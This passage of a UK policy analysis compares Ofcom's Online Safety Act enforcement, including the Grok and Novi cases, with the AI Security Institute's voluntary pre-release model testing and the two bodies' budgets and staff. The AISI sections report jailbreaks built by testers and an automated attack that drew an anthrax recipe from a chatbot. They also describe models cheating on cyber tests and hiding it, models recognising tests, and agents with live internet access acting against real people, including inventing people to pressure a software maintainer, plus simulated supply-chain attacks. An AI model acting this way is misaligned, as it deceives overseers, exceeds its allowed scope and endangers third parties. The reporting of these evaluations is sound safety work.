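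The standalone Grok app also changed, although Ofcom had said from the start that gaps in the Act prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images there. After talks with Ofcom, the developer stopped the app from generating or showing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It later blocked users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images, and stopped companion characters, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

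These changes to the app probably protected more people than anything the formal case has yet produced, but they do not all have the same legal backing. The Act's age-check rules give Ofcom some leverage if the developer lifts the restriction on pornographic images. The developer conceded the limit on bikini images in an area that Ofcom had just said it could not investigate. It is difficult to know how much credit Ofcom deserves, because the press, politicians and other countries' regulators were putting pressure on the developer at the same time.

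The 324 days fall between the lengths of two earlier Ofcom cases about age checks. Ofcom fined AVS after four to five months, while its *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy.com’s compliance* (2025) took more than a year. The X case involves harder judgements about risk assessments and moderation, and X will have a full opportunity to respond to any provisional findings, so a final decision is unlikely before 2027. By then, Grok's developer will have replaced the model that led to the case, perhaps several times.

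### Novi and the smaller AI cases

Three days after it opened the X case, Ofcom opened one against Novi, whose site joi.com offers AI companion characters. Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. The site comes under the Act because of its pornographic content. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) concerns the duty on age checks, in this case under section 12, and the duty under section 36 to keep a written record of whether children are likely to use the service.

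Ofcom still listed the case as open in June 2026 and does not appear to have announced an outcome since. Even if Ofcom wins, the result will be an age check. The investigation does not cover whether a companion encourages dependence or responds badly to a user in distress, which are people's usual worries about such products.

Ofcom has finished two smaller AI cases, and in both the provider blocked UK users. One was against Itai Tech, whose "nudification" site used software to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. According to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025), the case took eight months and closed in January 2026 after the company paid a penalty. The other, Ofcom's *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd’s compliance*, concerned the site pornhaven.ai and ended in March 2026 without findings.

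Itai Tech's site existed to make sexual images of people who had not agreed to them, but Ofcom acted against the company for breaching its duty to keep children from seeing pornography. This was a practical choice, because it is much easier to prove that a site has no age check than that a given image is illegal. However, the women in the photographs benefited only indirectly, since blocking UK visitors did not stop people elsewhere from uploading a British woman's picture.

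### Ofcom's enforcement record

By mid-January 2026 Ofcom had investigated 94 sites and apps under the Act, and by the end of that month it had issued six fines, according to the Mondaq briefing. That is a fairly busy start for a regime whose first safety duties had applied for only ten months. But the cases are concentrated on pornography and age checks, where breaches are easy to see. They provide less evidence of how Ofcom would handle a dispute over whether a large company's safeguards are good enough, which is the kind of dispute an AI developer is more likely to have.

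The results for children have been disappointing. Ofcom surveyed children in March and April 2025, before the duties to protect them began in July, and again in November and December. In the second survey, seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 recalled coming across harmful content, according to Ofcom's *Update tech firms responses to our call for action to protect children*. The survey relied on children's memories and covered online harm in general rather than harm from AI. On 3 November 2026 Baroness Keeley, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told witnesses that a recent Ofcom report showed "no significant change" in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties took effect.

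Several people who helped to shape the Act blame the regulator more than the law. They spoke at the same committee session, for which only an uncorrected transcript is available so far. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, argued that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". He read the report that Keeley had cited more generously, suggesting that exposure might stay level because new harms appear as fast as companies deal with old ones. Lorna Woods, an internet law professor whose work lies behind the Act's duty of care, said that Ofcom had concentrated on the measures Parliament had specified, such as age checks and takedown systems. But she thought it difficult to judge the regime yet because enforcement was only just beginning.

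Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, made a more specific complaint. He believes section 10 obliges platforms to look for illegal content before anyone reports it, and he told peers that Ofcom denied this in its written evidence. Ofcom's codes do recommend automatic detection of some material, so the disagreement seems to be about how far the Act itself requires it. This matters for AI images because if networks may wait for complaints, they don't need a detection system in place before another incident like Grok's, and the first victims may have to find the images themselves.

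Ofcom defends its general approach in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*. It regulates more than 100,000 companies, and it says formal investigations, like criminal court cases, can take a long time. In its experience, talking to a company often prevents or repairs harm sooner. Ofcom also puts much of the responsibility on the companies, arguing that many of the larger ones have the resources to do more and are not yet doing enough.

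Snapchat's new risk assessment and the restrictions on standalone Grok both support this defence. X's handling of hate and terrorist content is weaker evidence. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of such content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was taking the illegal material down. The targets measured only the speed of review, so meeting them didn't show that removal was effective. The defence also doesn't answer Collins's objection, because he disputes Ofcom's view of what the law requires, and quicker conversations with companies won't settle that.

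### How far the powers reach into a model

Ofcom could in principle apply several of its powers to an AI model's safeguards, if the model runs inside a regulated service. If a social network's chatbot kept producing sexual images of real people, Ofcom could demand the company's internal test results, watch how the image filter handles a set of prompts, and appoint an expert to find out why the filter fails. If this revealed a breach, Ofcom could, in its final decision, order the company to fix it. The company might do so by changing the filter, retraining the model or removing the image tool, with much the same effect for users.

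Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand only information it needs for its online safety functions, and an order in a final decision must relate to a duty the company has broken. So if a chatbot's service has duties about illegal content, Ofcom can ask how often the chatbot helps users commit fraud. It would struggle to justify a general test of the model's ability to break into computer networks, because the Act does not require providers to keep that ability low.

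Some subjects are borderline. Because terrorism is a priority offence, Ofcom could reasonably want to know whether a search assistant gives out instructions for making a weapon. It could check whether the service refuses such requests and how easily users get around the refusal. But the Act would not obviously entitle Ofcom to a version of the model without safeguards, which a tester needs to measure the underlying capability.

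Ofcom's powers are also limited in when they apply. Ofcom could ask X how it had assessed a new version of Grok before adding it to the network, and could fine X if the assessment was inadequate, but Ofcom could not order SpaceXAI to delay training the model or hold back its release to other customers.

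## How does the AI Security Institute test models, and how does it get access?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a model by giving it hard tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and comparing the results with those of human experts and earlier models. It relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, which they often do before release. This has let British officials see some of the world's most capable models early. But in September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released a model without showing it to the Institute first, and the Institute had no legal power to require access.

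### The steps of an evaluation

Under voluntary agreements with the main developers, the Institute can use models before their release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It also gets more access than a customer would. Developers usually surround a model with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute, as a trusted tester, can turn these off. A test with the filters on could badly understate what the model can do once somebody gets round them.

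The Institute does not need permission to test open-weight models, however, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that one such model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills.

The testers then choose a risk and turn it into specific tasks, since "cyber-attack" and "biological weapon" are too broad to test. In chemistry and biology, the Institute has asked models to answer open-ended questions, write laboratory procedures and work out what went wrong in an experiment. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models did better than PhD-level experts at all three. Other teams study how models persuade people, or whether a model would sabotage safety research. The Institute also tests safeguards. In October 2026 it found that leaving dangerous data out of the training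 of open-weight biology models was effective, but that further training by somebody else might remove the protection.

Testers need a human baseline to interpret a model's score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the baseline for its main set of short cyber tasks. The Institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete at a given success rate. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

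In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring exceeded even the faster trend. The tests were also nearing the limit of what they could measure. One of the two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample for estimating a trend, and AISI acknowledges that a larger one could raise or lower the estimate.

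During a test, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools without a person directing each one. The testers repeat each task because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. They also limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model may process. A low limit makes it easier to compare models over time, while a high one gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get them to do.

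Testers also have to check how a model got its result. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating had tried to cheat in the cyber tests, by breaking the rules or going outside the task to find a shortcut. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often gave no sign of it. A high score may therefore overstate a model's skill unless testers check the record of what it did.

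The Institute discusses its results with the developer and suggests fixes. The government defends this arrangement in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the Institute has tested more than 30 models and that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before release. The public sees only some of the results. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, would not say in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute early access to their latest models, because the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. Outsiders therefore have difficulty checking how often the findings have led to changes.

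AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 are among the few with public details. The testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

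### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The Institute's best-known test is The Last Ones, a cyber range (a mock computer network for practice attacks) that imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. To do this, it must find out what is on the network, steal login details and move from one machine to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones so that testers can measure partial progress.

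A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. An earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave 14 hours for the same range. Either is about two days' work, but both figures are estimates, so the comparison with humans is only rough.

| Model | Token limit per run | Result on The Last Ones |
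|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| **Claude Opus 4.6**, higher limit | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| **Claude Mythos Preview**, first version tested (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 steps on average; 3 of 10 runs completed |
| **GPT-5.5** (spring 2026) | 100 million | 3 of 10 runs completed |
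| **Claude Mythos Preview**, newer version (May 2026) | 100 million | 6 of 10 runs completed |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It completed an average of 22 steps, but three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have stopped after about 18 on average. The steps also differ greatly in difficulty. The best run by any earlier model also reached 22 steps, but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need according to the first estimate, which leaves more than half of the work in the last ten steps.

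Ten runs are too few to rank models closely. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) first reported two complete runs for GPT-5.5, while AISI's figures in May gave three. Three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six for the newer version of Mythos Preview could be partly luck. Stronger evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, the Institute's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer one completed it in three of ten runs.

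The results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million, some models' scores rose by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who can pay for more computing might therefore do better than the table suggests, without being more skilled.

In other ways, the range is easier to attack than a real network. The model starts inside the network, no defenders try to stop it, and it loses nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. That seems right, because the range is a good test of whether a model can keep a long attack going but shows little about how many real companies it could break into.

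A simulation may also fail to show how a model would behave in the real world if the model can recognise the test. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in a supposedly isolated environment worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its staff. A model that detects a test could act more cautiously than usual, or take more risks because it treats everything as a game.

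### Tests with live internet access

In July 2026 some of the Institute's own tests affected real people. AISI was comparing an older cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within an hour. This incident was separate from one earlier that month, in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test.

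The Institute found that agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

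The figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

The set-up partly caused this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. OpenAI has pointed out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

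The Institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It published an update on its security in October and an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved this way, and it plans an outside review by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models. The Institute deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but the behaviour went on for up to three days before anyone noticed, and the people at risk had never agreed to be part of a test.

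On 28 September AISI published results from a safer test of the same question. Its testers ran GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, in a complete simulation to see whether it would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software other people rely on). It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports a rate of 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had again turned off OpenAI's cyber filters, so customers might not see the same behaviour.

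OpenAI published its own safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September, the day it began releasing Astra. The Institute had tested Astra before then, but this result only became public 25 days after the release began.

### What developers have promised

The Institute's access to models began with promises from 2023. In June that year, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. According to AISI's summary of the Bletchley Park summit in November, governments and leading companies agreed that testing was important. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the new body would test new types of frontier AI before and after release.

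The Institute had started testing models before release by February 2024. In May, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2024), expressed concern about suggestions that some developers had not made their models available. The committee evidently could not find out for certain which developers had kept to the agreement, and it wanted the next government to name any that had refused access and to publish the reasons.

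Access seems to have improved after that. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published their reports in November and December 2024. Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement with the Institute in December 2025, and Microsoft began a collaboration in May 2026. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

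The same Lords debate also showed how fragile this access was. A peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to non-US citizens. The order affected users in general, and the Institute had already had early access to both models. But the US government had shown itself willing to decide who abroad could use an American model.

### The interruption of September 2026

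The Institute had not tested Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its pre-release tests. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, in a letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. He added that the Institute had tested another new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

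Three weeks later the problem appeared to spread. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. That week Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give their new models to the Institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

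The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". It is hard to see how the Institute got early access to Astra under that policy, unless the Americans had finished their own tests of it first.

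It is less clear whether the same request explains the decision about Mythos 5.1. Mint treats that decision as a sign that Anthropic was complying, but Bloomberg had reported that the company gave the Institute no explanation. The Financial Times, quoting British officials, described a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The White House's involvement in late September is well supported, and it probably played a part in the earlier decision too.

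On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, announced that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He attributed this to several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including a meeting hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the result as a reversal by Washington. But Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access, and ministers never confirmed that the Institute had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

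The tests of Argon do not show that the dispute is over, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Google had also announced Argon on 30 September, with restricted access, so some of the tests may have come after people outside the company first used it. Narayan did not list the other models, and it is unclear whether they include Opus 5.5, the two newer GPT-6 models or Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

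### If a developer refuses, delays or ignores a finding

The day after Narayan's speech, the Commons business committee questioned the developers and senior officials. De Zoete confirmed that the Institute still does not certify models, and told MPs that it could not stop a company from releasing a model the Institute considered dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for the moment.

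If a developer refuses access, the Institute can ask again, and ministers can lobby on its behalf, as they did in September. It can also wait for the release and test the product as any customer could. By then the model is in use, and the developer's filters limit what the testers can learn. If the developer provides the model late, the Institute has to either shorten the test or deliver the results after the release.

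A developer can also take part in the test and then ignore the result. The Institute could respond by warning ministers and the security services, or by publishing its findings. Publicity is probably its strongest form of pressure, since a developer would not want to explain why it had released a model against the advice of government scientists. But publishing may make the developer less willing to share its next model, and revealing a weakness before it is fixed could help attackers.

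OpenAI and Anthropic assured MPs that they would not ignore a serious warning. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would investigate immediately and could stop a model's training or release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if the Institute or the intelligence services produced convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both promises are limited because developers do not always control a model once another company is hosting it. The developer would also still decide whether the evidence was convincing.

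Duff Gordon said OpenAI had recently cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons. But OpenAI based the decision on its own tests, so the example doesn't show that it would do the same on the Institute's advice.

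The companies, whose goodwill the Institute depends on, also disagreed about whether promises were enough. Speaking to MPs, Booth-Smith called for binding rules and Duff Gordon called for some, starting with a duty to report incidents. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was technical standards, while Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators.

### The case for voluntary access

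The most visible advantage is speed. Within weeks of its first results on Mythos Preview, the Institute had obtained a newer version of the model and published much higher scores for it. Ofcom's formal investigation of X has taken almost a year without reaching a provisional decision. This comparison makes the Institute look better than it should, because Ofcom may have to defend its findings in court and the Institute does not. Still, information about a new model loses value quickly, and a slower process could easily assess a model that its developer has already replaced.

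Supporters can also argue that cooperation makes companies more open. Companies have given the Institute versions of their models without the usual filters, which a developer worried about a fine might be much less willing to do. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the range of models the Institute can test. This claim is plausible but hard to verify, since most of the exchange is private. Relying on cooperation also gives the Institute a reason to avoid upsetting the companies, although it has still published unflattering results about GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Astra.

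The privacy also makes the Institute harder to hold to account. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked in July to meet the Institute and had received no confirmation until that week, almost two months later. Delays like this matter because Parliament has to rely on the Institute's own account of how well the voluntary system works, though one slow reply does not prove a habit of secrecy.

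Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, objected in the Commons on 20 May that the Institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Her example shows that having a testing body does not protect the public from every harmful product. It is weaker evidence of the quality of the tests, because the government has not disclosed whether the Institute had early access to xAI's models. Even a good test might not have helped, since the developer would still have been free to release an image tool with weak safeguards.

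In November the committee found that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers had told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but they apply different thresholds for what counts as unsafe and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A company can therefore keep its promise to the Institute and still release a model that another developer would hold back.

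The last argument for voluntary access is that it reaches companies a British law might struggle to control. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and they build and test their models largely outside the UK. A cooperative developer can send the Institute a model before releasing it in Britain, when a regulator would have no British product to investigate.

The weakness in this argument is that the companies' consent is not much use if their own government objects, as it did in September. A British right of access would have faced the same problem. Parliament could fine an American company for withholding a model, but the company might then have to choose between paying the fine and defying the White House. Diplomacy apparently did change the White House's position within about three weeks, though on terms that neither government has published.

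## How do the two bodies compare in staff, skills and money?

Ofcom has several times as many people working on online safety as the AI Security Institute has technical staff, but the Institute probably has more people who can test an advanced AI model. Their budgets for this work are closer than their headcounts.

| | Ofcom's online safety work | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget, 2025/26** | £72.6 million, or £92 million on a wider count | £66 million |
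| **Staff** | 556 full-time equivalents (2025/26) | Technical staff plus policy, operations and strategy teams |
| **Specialists** | Around 100 technology experts and 60 AI experts across all of Ofcom (February 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (July 2026) |
| **Source of money** | Radio spectrum licence receipts, until fees from online services replace them | Taxation |
| **Later funding** | Fees from regulated online services | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million over an unstated period |

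### Ofcom's growth since it took on online safety

The figure of 556 comes from Narayan's answer to an MP in February 2026, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. The MP also asked how many staff were leading investigations, but Narayan did not give a number, explaining that Ofcom moves people between teams as demand changes. Ofcom probably has fewer than 1,900 staff in total, judging by the total pay bill and median pay in *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). That would mean about three in ten or more work on online safety.

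The number of technical specialists at Ofcom is less clear. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom had 100 technology experts and 60 AI experts (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). He did not make clear whether the 100 included the 60, or how many of these experts worked on telecoms or broadcasting. Ofcom's *staff in data science and data analytics roles* (2026), a freedom of information reply from summer 2026, counts only 27 staff because the request covered only those with "data" in their job title.

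The government began funding Ofcom's online safety work in 2020, three years before the Online Safety Act passed, and the total had reached about £281 million by the end of 2025/26. The annual online safety budget rose 75%, from £41.6 million in 2022/23 to £72.6 million in 2025/26. In 2024/25 Ofcom used extra temporary staff to cover short-term skills gaps in online safety. The following year it spent less on temporary staff and recruitment, but its overall staff costs rose by £16 million, largely because of online safety and other new duties.

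Ofcom hired some of these people before it had any rules to enforce. Its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of Ofcom* (2025) that it set up supervision teams while it was still writing its codes. These teams learn how a company's systems work and keep in regular contact with it. By May 2025 they had 60 to 70 people dealing with about 50 companies, an average of little more than one person per company, although the largest companies presumably get several.

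### What Ofcom's specialists do

Dawes told MPs that age checks were "quite easy and tangible to measure", since a tester can see whether a site has one and try to get past it. She found it harder to define a good recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses what each user sees next. Every user gets a different feed, and a long run of posts may harm a child even if each post would look fairly mild to a moderator.

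Ofcom therefore studies both the software and what happens to its users. It has launched a regular tracker of children's online safety, a panel of children and a study that measures their online activity directly. Its behavioural researchers audit how services present their safety measures and run randomised trials, in which different groups see different versions of a measure. They have also used a game designed for research. These methods can show whether people notice a reporting button or understand a warning, which a purely technical test would miss.

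Other teams focus on technology. In 2025/26 they looked at the effects of search services that use generative AI and evaluated defences against deepfakes. Ofcom also has an Online Safety Technology Lab, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom’s Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26*. Ofcom's November 2026 research on AI companions includes a discussion paper, listed on its *research statistics and data* page.

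But Ofcom also needs AI skills for its own office work. It has been developing a tool to find common themes in consultation responses, and Digital Watch's *UK Ofcom sets out AI safety and innovation strategy* describes a pilot "data lake", a shared store meant to make data on spectrum licences and online safety easier to use. With these projects under way, Ofcom's 60 AI experts cannot all be spending their time on chatbots, let alone on the models behind them.

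### The Institute's specialists

DSIT's annual report (2026) put the Institute's technical staff at over 100. AISI lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article published in *The Indian Express* in May 2026, gives the Institute only "roughly 100 employees" in all, but the reporter may have used the technical figure for the whole organisation.

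The Institute's technical staff work in fields where Ofcom needs less expertise. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists cyber security, chemistry, biology and software engineering among the subjects the Institute had tested by the end of 2025. Machine learning researchers study how models behave and how to get round their safeguards. Evaluation engineers build the test environments and the software that runs a model through its tasks. The Institute gives away some of this software, a platform called Inspect, which DSIT describes as an international reference point for AI evaluations.

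The *New York Times* reporter watched four of the Institute's experts try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. This work needs people skilled in machine learning to write the algorithm and biologists to judge whether the recipe would work, which is a good reason to employ both in one organisation.

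Several of the Institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Between them, Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. They know how these companies work from the inside, though some people will reasonably worry about how close they remain to former colleagues.

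The staff count also excludes outside researchers whom the Institute funds. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 each, enough for at least 25 projects.

### Fees and public money

Ofcom is meant to recover the cost of online safety regulation from the companies it regulates, but it had not started by the end of March 2026. It was still funding this work with licence fees for radio spectrum, the airwaves that mobile networks and broadcasters use. It would otherwise have passed this money to the government. Both bodies were therefore relying on public money, and AI companies with regulated chatbots had not yet paid a fee towards their own supervision. In July 2026 Ofcom still described the new fee system as forthcoming.

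The change will move the cost to online services, but Ofcom still has to stay within a spending cap. It also can't raise money by fining companies, because fines go to the government. It collected £47 million in penalties across all its work in 2025/26.

Ofcom's main budget table puts its spending on online safety at £72.6 million for 2025/26, but a chart in the same report and Narayan's answer both put it at £92 million. The larger figure probably includes a share of common costs such as offices and computer systems. Ofcom's spending is 10% or 39% more than the Institute's budget, depending on which figure is used.

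The government funds the Institute through its spending plans. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the Institute would receive £240 million. DSIT (2025) later divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it said would "maintain current operations". The yearly amount was £6 million less than the Institute's 2025/26 budget, and inflation would have reduced its value every year. This was a rather tight plan for an organisation working in such a fast-changing field.

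In October 2026 the government added £120 million to the AI Security Institute's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards, but doesn't say what period it covers, so the annual increase is not publicly known. In the same announcement, funding for a different body, the AI Economics Institute, covers three years. If the £120 million also covered three years, the AI Security Institute would have about £100 million a year, or £90 million a year if it covered four.

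The announcement followed a series of security incidents involving AI models, which The Straits Times describes in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the technology trade association techUK called the increase a "welcome win" and said it had asked for more money for the Institute. Companies may find it easier to support a bigger Institute than a bigger regulator, since the Institute cannot fine them.

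The Budget also gave other organisations money for AI security, separate from the Institute's £120 million. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), it set aside £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative.

The Institute is well funded by international standards. Its American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the Institute's, according to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's site (2026). This implies about £60 million for the Institute, so the comparison seems to leave out the new funding.

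### The £10 million for regulators in 2024

In 2024, Sunak's government promised £10 million to help several regulators, including Ofcom, respond to AI. That May, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the money "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), especially compared with the leading AI developers' revenues in the UK alone.

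The committee was right that £10 million was very little to share, though revenue is a slightly odd yardstick because a regulator does not need to match the income of the companies it oversees. Ofcom's budget for online safety alone rose by £19 million between 2023/24 and 2024/25, almost twice the whole £10 million. That budget grew because a new Act gave Ofcom specific duties, and a regulator without a new Act could not expect the same.

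The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, is an example. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, appeared with Breeze before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. She said the commission's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, though a small increase was expected for the coming year, and that the lack of resources was a significant problem for its work on AI. Breeze said Ofcom was "resourced to meet" the challenge of keeping up with AI. The committee's 2024 criticism therefore applies better to some other regulators than to Ofcom today.

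### Pay, recruitment and computing

Half of Ofcom's staff earned more than £65,774 in 2025/26, including bonuses and benefits but not pensions, and a quarter earned at least £89,836. These figures cover everyone from lawyers to spectrum engineers, so they don't show what Ofcom pays an AI specialist. Staff turnover was 7.6%, lower than in previous years, but this figure also covers the whole organisation.

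There seems to be no equivalent published median for the Institute, which has to compete with AI companies for the same small group of people. DSIT set up a function to bring leading AI specialists into government, and the Institute promises recruits a structure that lets it "operate like a startup". Some people choose it over industry. Xander Davies, who leads the team in the anthrax test, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His example doesn't show how many others turn the Institute down or how long those who join will stay.

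Computing costs are also hard to compare. Ofcom spent £26.1 million on information technology in 2025/26, but this covers the whole organisation. DSIT's plan gives the Institute's budget as a single sum, without separating computing from salaries. The Institute probably needs much more computing power per specialist than Ofcom does. Ten runs of its main cyber test on one model can use a billion tokens, at the limit of 100 million tokens a run. Ofcom can instead order a company to test its own system and hand over the results, so the company pays for most of the computing.

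This may partly explain the difference in spending per person. Ofcom's smaller budget figure is about £131,000 for each member of its online safety staff. The Institute's budget is as much as £660,000 for each technical specialist, but that also covers computing, research grants and all its other staff.

### Why headcounts say little about skill

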